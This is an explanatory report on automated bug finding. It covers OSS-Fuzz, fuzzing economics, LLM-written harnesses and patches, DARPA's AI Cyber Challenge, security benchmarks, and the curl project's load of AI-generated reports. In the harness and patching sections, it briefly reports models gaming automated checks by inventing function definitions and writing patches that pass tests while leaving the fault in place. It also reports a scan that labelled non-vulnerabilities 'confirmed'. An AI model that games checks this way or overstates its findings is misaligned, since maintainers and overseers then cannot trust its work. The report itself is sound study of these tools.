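The fuzzer then repeats a loop that *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) describes. It picks an input from its pool, changes it slightly, for example by flipping a bit, and runs the harness on the result while recording which parts of the code execute. If the program crashes, the fuzzer reports the input. If the input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool for further changes. The fuzzer discards all other inputs.

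Suppose the image library rejects any file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes, and checks them one at a time. A fuzzer that guesses all four at random succeeds about once in 4.3 billion (256⁴) tries. A fuzzer that records coverage keeps an input with the right first byte, because that input reaches the second check, and works from there. If it changes one random byte at a time and picks evenly from its saved inputs, it needs only about 10,000 tries.

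Many dangerous errors don't crash a program. Code that reads slightly past the end of a block of memory may keep running with the wrong data. OSS-Fuzz therefore builds each project with sanitizers, which add checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory.

Google's servers rebuild most projects once a day and fuzz the new version. After a crash, the system checks whether the bug is a duplicate, shortens the input as much as possible, and looks for the change that introduced the fault. It searches by testing the version halfway between a working one and a crashing one, then repeatedly halving the remaining gap, so 1,000 changes take about ten tests. The maintainers then receive a private report with the crashing input. The report becomes public after 90 days, or 30 days after a fix if that comes sooner. The system keeps rerunning the input and closes the report when the input no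 longer causes a crash.

The attached input saves the maintainers much of the triage work, because they can confirm the fault by running the input and watching the program fail.

### Who can join

To qualify for OSS-Fuzz, a project needs "a significant user base" or a critical role in the world's IT infrastructure, according to Google's *Accepting New Projects*. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* page refers to "established projects that have a critical impact on infrastructure and user security." Google decides case by case, considering whether attackers can reach the code remotely and how many users and other projects depend on it. Google says it hopes to relax the rule. Anthropic later used the rule to choose targets for its AI scan of open-source code.

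A small package with many dependents could qualify in principle. But the application must name an established contributor to the project as a contact, and somebody has to write the harnesses and build instructions. An abandoned package has nobody to fill either role, even if many programs rely on it.

Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page says the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects by May 2025. Kato and colleagues count 1,320 projects in August 2025. The npm registry alone has about 3,000 times as many packages as OSS-Fuzz has projects, though most are far smaller than a typical OSS-Fuzz project.

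Ding and Le Goues found entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for only 98 of the 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs they studied. Most of the bugs wouldn't merit an entry, since about half mainly make a program crash or hang, and only 2% let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory, which can lead to taking over the machine. But OSS-Fuzz had also found thousands of severe bugs, and tools that rely on CVE numbers could warn users about almost none of them.

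### How quickly maintainers fix the bugs

Ding and Le Goues studied OSS-Fuzz bugs from 316 projects, reported up to October 2020. The median bug was detected five days after the version in which OSS-Fuzz estimated it was introduced, and the median fix came 5.3 days after detection. Of the bugs that maintainers fixed, 90% were fixed within the 90-day deadline. But 22% of all bugs were unfixed, and those had been open for a median of 437 days.

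About half of the unfixed bugs were crashes that happen only sometimes with the same input. Maintainers left 86% of these unfixed, compared with 12% of other bugs. They fixed the most dangerous memory errors in a median of 2.8 days.

The five-day detection figure is too optimistic for old code. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) traced about 8,000 bugs back to the source code change that most likely caused them. The median bug lasted 324 days from that change to its fix, although maintainers needed only two days once they had the report. Ding and Le Goues had relied on OSS-Fuzz's own dating of the fault, whereas Keller and colleagues searched each project's history, including the years before it joined OSS-Fuzz. Of the bugs they traced, 47% were older than the project's use of fuzzing. They could trace only about a quarter of the fixed bugs they started with,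 so the exact figures may be off.

These bugs took most of a year to find and days to fix. With AI-generated reports, the delay tends to come at triage. The input attached to OSS-Fuzz reports probably explains part of the difference. The admission rule probably does too, because every project in the data had someone who had agreed to receive the reports.

That rule also makes it hard to learn how small projects would cope. Neither paper compares fix rates by project size or activity, so there is no direct evidence that thinly maintained projects fix fewer of their OSS-Fuzz bugs. Keller and colleagues provide a hint. The median of the projects' median repair times was 2.5 days, close to the two days for all bugs together, so a few large projects with many reports can't account for the quick repairs. But these times cover only bugs that somebody fixed, so a maintainer who never replied would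 not affect them.

A large project may also have few people fixing bugs. Keller and colleagues examined systemd, a core component of many Linux systems. Of the 1,627 people who had contributed code to it, only a small subset regularly fixed the bugs that OSS-Fuzz reported.

OSS-Fuzz's records also contain errors, some of them dangerous. *ARVO* (2024) reran old OSS-Fuzz crashes and identified 1,519 false positives, as well as bugs that OSS-Fuzz had wrongly marked as fixed. In one case, the supposed fix for a memory error only edited a README file. The flaw stayed open for about two years, while attackers could use the report to find an input that triggered it.

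### What one more bug costs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs to measure the benefit of using more machines. They found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding each additional bug in the same time takes several times as many machines as the previous one.

The reason is that flaws differ enormously in how easy they are to hit. Imagine a program in which one machine needs a day, on average, to find the easiest flaw, two days for the next, four for the one after that, and so on, doubling each time. Treating the averages as exact gives this table:

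| Machines | Time to find the easiest flaw | Flaws found within a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 1 |
| 2 | 12 hours | 2 |
| 4 | 6 hours | 3 |
| 8 | 3 hours | 4 |
| 1,024 | 1.4 minutes | 11 |

With 1,024 machines instead of one, the finder reaches the easiest flaw about a thousand times faster but finds only ten more flaws in the day. Finding a twelfth flaw that day would take another 1,024 machines.

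In reality chance plays a part. If a fraction p of inputs triggers a flaw, the probability of hitting it at least once in n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the expected number of finds is the sum of these probabilities over all the flaws. A flaw that one input in a million triggers has a 63% chance of turning up in a million inputs and an 86% chance in two million. For a flaw that one input in a billion triggers, the chances are 0.1% and 0.2%. Doubling the machines doubles the odds of finding the rare flaw, but they remain tiny.

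Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by rescaling the timings of smaller runs. They assumed that machines share their discoveries instantly, so each new bug would take more computing in practice. Their result also depends on flaws ranging from a few easy ones to very many rare ones, and it wouldn't hold for a program with a single flaw left. Practitioners who discussed it with them pointed out that a better fuzzer can make flaws easier to hit, sometimes by orders of magnitude. A new harness can do the same by opening up code that no amount of computing could reach before.

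In the example, fuzzing one previously unfuzzed program for a day on 1,024 machines finds 11 flaws, while fuzzing 1,024 such programs for a day on one machine each finds 1,024. Once a defender has fuzzed a program heavily and fixed the flaws found, an attacker needs far more machine time than the defender used to find a new one. In a package that nobody has fuzzed, an attacker needs only one machine for a day. Böhme and Falk say that most of the vulnerabilities in an unfuzzed target take relatively few resources to find.

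In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects and the second in 20%. By the 26th session the rate had dropped below 5%, and after that it stayed around 2.2%. At one session a day, that is still about eight sessions a year that find a bug. Kato and colleagues simulated adding sessions on days with risky code changes in 15 C and C++ projects, and even their most efficient strategy needed about 92 extra sessions per vulnerability.

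Some of the bugs found later are old ones that were hard to reach, and others come from new code. Keller and colleagues found that bug reports declined over time in 95% of projects, but only 52% showed a decline when they left out bugs older than the project's use of fuzzing. Fuzzing seems to clear much of a project's backlog early, then find new bugs roughly as fast as developers introduce them.

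It is less clear what the first fuzzing session would find in the long tail. Shirai and colleagues warn that OSS-Fuzz projects are mostly prominent and carefully developed, so other projects may well contain more bugs. But many packages in the tail are too small to contain many bugs, and JavaScript packages don't normally have the memory errors that fuzzers are best at catching.

### Harnesses, written by people and by models

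Most small projects have missed out on these easy first finds, partly because of the admission rule and partly because someone has to write the harness. Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2025) report in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* that this takes considerable effort and knowledge of the program, and that people still write most harnesses by hand. A bad harness may test only the code that is easiest to reach.

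In a post on its security blog, Google (2018) offered projects $1,000 for joining OSS-Fuzz and up to $20,000 for an ideal setup. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* rewards page now lists up to $5,000 for a first integration and up to $15,000 for an ideal one. Google had paid $600,000 in total by the time of SecurityWeek's report, *Google Shells Out $600,000 for OSS-Fuzz Project Integrations*. The money can make the work worthwhile for a volunteer, but only if OSS-Fuzz admits the project.

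Harnesses last well. Görz and colleagues followed 342 C and C++ projects and found that the share of code the fuzzers reached fell only slightly over several years. About 5% of fuzz targets had lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. The losses come mostly from new features that the old harness doesn't exercise, so a small package that rarely changes might need only one harness for years.

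Poor fuzzing coverage can go unnoticed. The developers of curl, a widely used download tool, once accidentally cut their coverage drastically and learned of it only from a security review in 2024. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, a post by one of the company's security researchers, reports that GStreamer, which opens audio and video files on many Linux desktops, had two active fuzzers after seven years in OSS-Fuzz, compared with 139 for the encryption library OpenSSL. GStreamer's fuzzers reached about 19% of its code, and in December 2024 the researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. Some enrolled projects fail to build, so OSS-Fuzz isn't testing them at all, though their developers may think Google is protecting them.

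Since 2023, Google has used language models to write harnesses. In the process SC Media describes, the model writes a harness and the system compiles it, sending any error messages back to the model for correction. The harness then runs briefly so that the model can fix faults in it before the real fuzzing begins. Finally, the model examines any crashes to work out their causes.

OSS-Fuzz's use of AI had turned up 26 vulnerabilities by November 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. One had been in OpenSSL for two decades. OpenSSL is closely tested, so if it still had code that no fuzzer had properly explored, projects with two harnesses or none probably have much more of it.

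Models also write bad harnesses. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) examines three harness-generation systems on 29 OSS-Fuzz projects. A model can pass the automatic checks by making up its own definition of a function, so the harness compiles and runs without testing the real code. The researchers added a check for this, made other improvements, and tested the new version on 243 functions. In one-hour runs, over 78% of the harnesses increased coverage of their target function, and the work uncovered 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 11 projects.

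Fuzz harnesses have become very cheap to generate. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026), researchers generated harnesses for 115 targets in 23 projects for about $300 in model fees, or $2.60 each. They spent another $500 generating better starting inputs for four of the projects. The results included three vulnerabilities in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, and two in GraalJS, a JavaScript engine that was not in OSS-Fuzz. The maintainers had confirmed all five and fixed four.

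To test whether more harnesses would find more bugs, the researchers returned to five projects where harnesses for the five most promising targets had found bugs, and added harnesses for the next five targets in each. These 25 extra harnesses produced no new memory-safety crashes in runs of the same length. Five projects is a small sample, but the result suggests that a handful of well-chosen harnesses, costing perhaps $15 in model fees, could find most of the bugs this kind of fuzzing can reach in a project.

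At that price, the cost of writing harnesses no longer explains why the long tail of open-source projects isn't fuzzed. But the trials so far don't show what would happen there, because Google's work and the 2025 study covered projects already in OSS-Fuzz, and the 2026 researchers had arranged to collaborate with projects before they started. In an abandoned package, a $2.60 harness could find the same kinds of bug, but there would be no maintainer to receive the report.

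Google's OSS-Fuzz now also attaches AI-written patches to some reports. Announcing the change in *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledge that finding more vulnerabilities "increases the security burden on maintainers." An AI agent called CodeMender looks for the cause of the crash and writes a fix. The system checks that the fix compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests, and Google engineers also review it during the trial period. The service covers memory errors in C and C++ projects, and Google withholds patches from projects that ban AI-written code. Kilian and Ingram do not say how many patches maintainers have accepted.

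### What fuzzing misses

A fuzzer detects only bugs that cause a crash or trigger a sanitizer, so it may miss a bug that shows one customer another customer's invoices. Keller and colleagues compared OSS-Fuzz bugs with the catalogued vulnerabilities of the same projects, and only 9.2% of the bugs were of the same type as one of those vulnerabilities. No type of OSS-Fuzz crash corresponded to broad categories such as improper access control, credential handling or cryptography. Developers can extend fuzzers to detect more kinds of misbehaviour, but often only after someone has shown them what to look for. For example, Google adapted its Java fuzzing to catch Log4Shell only after that flaw became public.

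Even bugs that cause crashes can be hard to trigger. GitHub's researcher describes a web server that divides by zero if a visitor sends a padding value of exactly 4,312. The fuzzer ran that function 1,910 times without trying the value, although a coverage report would have shown the code as tested. One flaw in libxml2, a library that reads XML files, takes an input larger than two gigabytes to trigger, but a common fuzzer limits inputs to one megabyte. An attack on a flaw in the PDF library Poppler took 12 hours to run, but fuzzers usually allow each input well under a second.

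A fuzzer also can't find bugs in code that its harnesses don't reach, which can include a project's dependencies. Poppler had 16 fuzzers in OSS-Fuzz and about 60% coverage, which GitHub's researcher considered above average. Evince, the Ubuntu document viewer that uses Poppler, also installed DjVuLibre, a library for a format once used for scanned documents. OSS-Fuzz didn't test DjVuLibre, and the researcher found a critical flaw in it. A colleague then built an attack that took over a machine when its user opened a malicious file. Few people still use the format, but the library was installed by default on millions of computers.

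## The AI Cyber Challenge: what finding and patching a bug costs

For most of its history, OSS-Fuzz has found crashes and left the repairs to maintainers. The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that the US military research agency DARPA ran with its health counterpart ARPA-H, tested whether automated systems could find and fix bugs without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. The organisers published what the systems cost to run, so the final is a good starting point for estimating the cost per bug.

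### Planted flaws and points

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, reconstructed the final from the organisers' database and the teams' code. Some of them had helped organise the final or competed in it. Each team built a "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds and repairs flaws by itself, which had to run without human help for about 143 hours. Each system had a budget of up to $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

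The organisers sent out 53 challenges based on real C and Java projects, including curl, systemd, Wireshark and XZ Utils. In some, the system had to search the whole codebase, and in others only a recent change to it. The organisers planted 63 flaws. They modelled most of them on old vulnerabilities but wrote them by hand so that a language model couldn't just recall the answer. Every scored project came with a working OSS-Fuzz setup, including harnesses, which somebody would have to build first for most small packages.

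A team earned up to two points for a proof (an input that triggers the flaw), up to six for a patch, and up to one for judging correctly whether another tool's bug report was real. It could also "bundle" its results by stating that a certain proof, patch and report concerned the same flaw. A correct bundle earned up to seven points, and an incorrect one lost as many. Proofs, patches and report checks lost value with time, down to half at the deadline. The organisers then multiplied the total for each challenge by

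1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate.

A team that submits a proof and a patch halfway through the allotted time earns 1.5 and 4.5 points, and a correct bundle adds half of that sum, for a total of nine. If half the team's submissions on this challenge are wrong, a multiplier of 0.94 reduces the total to 8.4 points. A maintainer who received one false report for every true one would lose much more than 6% of her time, so the penalty was small relative to the burden that false reports place on volunteers. Penalties still mattered among the top teams. Theori, a US and South Korean security company, lost 16.3 points to them and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, a New York security firm.

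### Fuzzers and language models together

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. Patches took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 real flaws and patched 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

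Most teams ran two searches side by side. In one, a fuzzer searched with help from a language model. The model read the harness, worked out what kind of input the program accepted, and wrote a Python script to produce good starting inputs. When the fuzzer got stuck at a check, the model wrote an input to get past it. In the other search, the model read the code itself, picked out suspicious functions and tried to write a crashing input directly. The two searches exchanged results. Even the model's failed attempts gave the fuzzer starting points close to the flaw, and the model used the fuzzer's coverage records to find code that no input had reached yet.

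This helps with compressed files, for example. A fuzzer that flips bits in a compressed file usually corrupts the compressed data, so the program rejects the file. A model can instead write a script that builds the harmful content first and then compresses it.

To repair a bug, the model looked for the cause of the crash and wrote a fix. The system then recompiled the project, reran the crashing input and usually ran the project's own tests. If any of these steps failed, the model tried again with the error message. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, had eight different patching agents and stopped when one produced a valid patch.

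To measure what the language models added, Zhang and colleagues ran plain fuzzing on the same 63 flaws. It found 34 of them, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The competing systems found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing missed. For 15 of these, the challenge had narrowed the search to a recent change.

The ranking depended more on reliability than on technique. The systems of Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through the competition, and another team's system produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues think a system using only standard methods would have finished in the top three if it had kept running.

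### What the $152 paid for

DARPA announced an average cost of about $152 "per competition task." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reported this as the average cost of finding and patching a vulnerability. But Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the results ceremony, gives it as the cost per success, where a success is a single proof, patch, report check or bundle. Each of the seven teams could have several successes on the same flaw.

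The slides also give total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. The systems found 72 different flaws, planted and real, and patched 54 of them. That comes to about $5,000 in total spending per flaw found, or $6,600 per flaw patched.

One team working alone would pay less per flaw, because the seven teams found many of the same ones. Trail of Bits (2025) put its cost at $181 per point, or about $40,000 in total. It correctly matched a proof with a patch for 19 flaws, at about $2,100 each. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000, which was 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its model budget. It matched proofs with patches for 34 flaws, at about $3,000 each. These sums leave out the two years of work that went into the systems.

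They also leave out the work of the people who check the patches. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, a crashing input for each of the 63 planted flaws. Using a model from early 2025, it patched 33 correctly for a total of $120, or $3.62 per correct patch. For another 20 flaws, its patches compiled, stopped the crash and passed the tests, but people who read them found they were wrong. Some of these patches limited how many times an endless loop could run without correcting the error that made it endless.

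Checking the patches from Claude Code and a second, simpler agent took two person-weeks, or $8,000 at $100 an hour. Model fees for both agents were $341. In the final itself, about 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with 23% for a team called All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain.

### The systems after the final

All seven teams released their code, but when Chin, Kim and colleagues examined it more than half a year later, they found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams" (*OSS-CRS*, 2026). Atlantis needed over 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that no longer existed, though four other teams had added a standalone version or instructions for running their systems locally.

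Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, spent about eight person-days adapting the main bug-finding parts of Atlantis to run on a single machine. They ran it on eight OSS-Fuzz projects for up to a day each, with a model budget of $50 per project, and found ten new bugs, three of them severe. At the time of writing, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed one and not yet replied about the other six. The adapted version still works only on projects that someone has set up for OSS-Fuzz.

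The main users of the systems are the teams that built them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in critically important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis, and DARPA had awarded $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. These extra prizes gave the teams no reason to look at obscure packages. Theori now sells its system under the name Xint. Trail of Bits works mostly on open-source packages and, with the US health department, has built a separate system to look for flaws in medical devices. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slow to sign up, and Theori has agreements with fewer than five.

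### Prices from other searches

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) came closer to the long tail in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*. They tested 100 Python packages, 70 of them drawn at random from the 5,000 most downloaded on PyPI. Those 70 are still popular, but they weren't chosen for their importance and didn't need a harness.

Their agent, built on Claude, read a package's documentation and looked for rules the code should always obey. For example, if a function splits a dictionary into pieces, rejoining them should give the original. The agent then wrote a test that checked the rule on many generated inputs. In a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service, this test failed because the function kept returning the first piece.

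The agent produced 984 reports for $5,474, or $5.56 each. Maaz and colleagues reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56% to be real bugs, which gives $9.93 per real bug. They thought only 32% were worth sending to a maintainer, or about $17 per report worth sending. The two reviewers, scoring separately at first, agreed only modestly more often than chance, so the 56% figure is somewhat uncertain. Maaz and colleagues sent five bugs to maintainers, who merged three patches. In another case, a function that calculates Easter returned dates that weren't Sundays, and the maintainers replied that this was intended. These figures cover bugs of every kind, and a vulnerability would cost more to find.

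Anthropic has published the cost of whole searches by its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. The thousand-run campaign that Pesoli and colleagues cite searched OpenBSD and cost under $20,000. Its best find, a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash the machine, came from a run costing less than $50. But in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A finder therefore has to pay for all thousand runs. The campaign produced "several dozen" findings, and if that means about 40, each cost around $500. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000, and by April 2026 its developers had fixed three of the flaws found.

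The table lists separate costs for a candidate flaw, a confirmed flaw and a patch. Most of the figures are published totals divided by published counts, and none includes labor.

| Search | Candidate | Confirmed flaw | Patch or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, all teams | not published | $5,000 | $6,600 (credited in the final) |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code with crashing inputs supplied | – | – | $3.62 (correct on review) |
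| Chin and colleagues, model budget only | $40 | $100 | $133 (fixed by maintainers) |
| Maaz and colleagues, bugs of all kinds | $5.56 | $9.93 | $1,825 (merged by maintainers) |
| Carlini and colleagues, OpenBSD | about $500 | not published | not published |
| Carlini and colleagues, FFmpeg | not published | not published | $3,300 (fixed by maintainers) |

Some of the prices on the right are high only because few reports had reached that stage. Maaz and colleagues, for example, sent out five of their 984 reports. The cost per fix in FFmpeg should fall as its developers work through the remaining reports. The $3.62 patch was cheap because someone else had already found the flaw and supplied the input that triggers the crash.

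The Python figures allow a rough estimate for small packages. Searching a module, which is roughly one file or folder of code, cost $5.87 and produced about one report. If tiny packages behave like single modules, searching 10,000 of them would cost about $59,000 and yield about 10,500 reports, some 3,400 of them worth a maintainer's time. This supports the assumption that searching the long tail is now affordable. The number of vulnerabilities there is still uncertain, because packages outside the top 5,000 may be simpler or worse written.

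### CyberGym and the falling price of a result

Scores on CyberGym, a 2025 benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, give a rough idea of how fast models have improved. For each vulnerability, the model gets the code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, a collection of published results, lists scores from 29% to 60% for 2025 models, depending partly on the software around the model. By June 2026, according to LLM Stats (2026), Mythos Preview had reached 83.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 81.8%, and the best open model, GLM-5.1, 68.7%.

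The top scores have little room to rise. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the bug descriptions are too vague to work from, and notes that models sometimes crash the program through a different flaw, which doesn't count.

Finding a flaw is also harder than reproducing one from a description, so the CyberGym team ran GPT-5 without descriptions on the current code of 431 OSS-Fuzz projects. It triggered 56 crashes, which led to 22 confirmed new flaws, or about one for every twenty projects.

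A newer test, Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), uses more recent flaws, leaves out the description and also asks for patches, so its scores can't be compared with CyberGym's. In November 2026, the leading model, Wonder, scored 80.4% at $3.66 per task. MiMo V2.6 Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 75.4% at five cents per task, about a seventieth of Wonder's price.

Some expensive models do badly because they refuse security tasks, and Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55% in its ordinary version and 75% in the version Anthropic offers to security professionals it has vetted. An unvetted volunteer might do better with the five-cent model.

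### Whether cheap models find the same flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, saying that wider access would help attackers before defenders had fixed their software. Critics replied that cheaper models could already find the same flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight cheap models, most of them open, the function containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted it, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a few letters of text). Only one fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort, who works for the AI security company AISLE, thinks cheap models searching everywhere will find more flaws than a single brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

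A reader then tried one of the models on the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort ran six of the models three times each on both the faulty and repaired versions. All six found the flaw in the faulty version every time, but only one recognised the repaired version as safe every time, and three never did. In a library with 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, a model that catches all ten but also flags a third of the sound ones would produce about 3,340 reports, 99.7% of them false.

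Fort had also told the models where to look, and his OpenBSD question mentioned the kind of number overflow that causes the flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a security tester's essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a stricter test in which Semgrep, a company that sells code scanners, gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the right files and the usual tools but no hints. According to the essay, none of them identified either flaw. In the comments, Fort called his small-model tests "toy experiments" and pointed to curl, where AISLE's full system found six flaws after Mythos Preview had found one. The curl result is good evidence for AISLE's system, but that system uses a range of models, so the result doesn't show that cheap ones would be enough.

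The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) went further than Fort, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models is "just not true." He found Anthropic's figures suspicious because so few of the flaws had patches, and he objected that the company wouldn't release the details. One reader replied that without those details Schneier couldn't know the claim was false either. According to the LessWrong essay, Schneier apparently advises AISLE.

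In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic accepts that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building working attacks. It could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of free usage into the search. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in discovery was probably fewer false reports and better judgement of severity. Anthropic's figures fit this, since about nine in ten of the serious findings that reviewers checked were real.

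In code that nobody has searched before, most flaws are likely to be the easier ones, and the cheap models are probably good enough to find them. A better model, or a second one to check the results, would mainly reduce the number of false reports maintainers have to read.

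## curl: from worthless AI reports to too many good ones

When searching code costs a few dollars, most of the remaining work falls to whoever reads the results. The best public record of that work comes from curl, a program that moves data across the internet, and libcurl, the same code packaged as a library for other programs. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain libcurl. Daniel Stenberg, who has led the project since the 1990s, estimates in a post for its thirtieth anniversary that libcurl runs in thirty billion installations. In his blog and a weekly email called *Daniel's week*, he writes about nearly everything that happens to curl, including how many vulnerability reports arrive and how the team judges them.

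curl counts as a well-staffed project, but only just. No company or foundation owns it. Stenberg has worked on it full time since 2019, typically 50 hours a week, and support contracts that companies buy pay for him and a few others. Donations are small by comparison. In June 2026 Stenberg thanked two new sponsors for $1,000 a month each, and the project spends donations on things like conferences and hardware.

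### How the team handles a report

In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg describes a security team of seven experienced maintainers. Reports arrived privately through HackerOne, a website that manages vulnerability reports for software projects, and someone on the team usually replied within an hour. Several members then checked the claim, ran any code that came with it and questioned the reporter. This took a few hours to several days. Most reports did not describe a security problem, and the team closed them or moved them to the public bug list.

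An accurate report takes much more work than a false one. The team agrees on a severity (low, medium, high or critical), writes a patch, works out which version introduced the fault, and writes an advisory to publish with the next release. curl also maintains three older branches for users who can't upgrade, so somebody has to adapt each fix to those too.

### The end of the rewards

curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019. Stenberg counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards, or roughly $1,150 per flaw, and considers the programme quite successful.

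In 2025 curl began to receive many reports that read like careful research but described no real flaw. Language models wrote a good number of them. A Russian Linux news site, citing a January 2026 post by Stenberg, reports that the share of submissions confirmed as real flaws fell from more than 15% to less than 5%. That raised the number of reports the team read for each real flaw from about seven to more than twenty.

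Stenberg's newsletters that December gave weekly counts of submissions. On the 13th, he reported six, of which one was real and two were obvious AI junk. A week later there had been twelve and no confirmed flaw, and he felt he had done nothing all week but deal with them. Nine arrived the week after, including a report 736 lines long, and one was confirmed. Yet AI-powered tools had also found all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication in mid-December.

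Stenberg stopped the rewards on 31 January 2026, hoping to discourage people from sending in junk for a chance of payment. He also moved reporting to GitHub, the site that hosts curl's code, but called that a mistake within weeks and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the rewards.

In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says false AI reports have been "practically gone" since the spring. Ending the rewards may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because AI models improved over the same months and the number of reports rose after the rewards ended.

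### More reports, and better ones

The table puts together the figures Stenberg has published. He doesn't give a confirmation rate for every period.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | not given | more than 15% |
| 2025 | 3 to 4 a week (September) | under 5% |
| Three weeks of December 2025 | 27 on HackerOne | 2 |
| May 2026 | more than one a day | not given |
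| Week to 24 October 2026 | about ten a day | not given |
| Week to 21 November 2026 | 8 | 0 |

The May rate was double that of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. In a post called *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that he was by then spending almost all his days on security reports, and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. In June he apologised to other contributors because the reports had kept him from reviewing their work.

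By mid-November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the reward programme had produced in almost seven years. Only 14 of the 81 were memory errors that a safer programming language would probably have prevented. Fuzzing mostly catches such errors, so it would probably miss much of what AI is finding in curl.

Stenberg doesn't publish how many hours each report takes. At the four hours of triage assumed earlier, four reports a week take 16 hours and one a day takes 28. Ten a day take 280 hours a week, a full working week for seven people, before any fixes. Triage may take less time than this, since most reports now come with code that demonstrates the problem.

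As the team's first response, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July. curl issues its own CVE numbers, and issuers must reply within 72 hours about some critical flaws. Stenberg accepted the risk of missing that deadline, but no such case came up. In his account of the month, he describes immediate relief and calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

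Paying customers kept their support throughout July, so any worried company had a reason to sign a contract, but none did. Stenberg concludes that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have been waiting for somebody else to pay.

The reports resumed in August. The release of 14 October fixed 24 vulnerabilities, and the older branches needed 55 separate patches.

In May, SecurityWeek found no public report of anyone exploiting any of the 188 curl vulnerabilities catalogued by then. Curl ranks very high on flaws found, but few of them stay unfixed for long.

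### Five "confirmed" findings

In the spring of 2026 Stenberg was offered access to Mythos Preview and accepted, but never received it. Instead, somebody who already had access scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him the report on 6 May.

The report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the team had expected a long list and needed several hours to work through even this short one. Three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity, which the team planned to fix in the June release.

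The same report described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and almost all of them were real. The model was good at finding errors in code but much worse at judging whether the errors were security risks.

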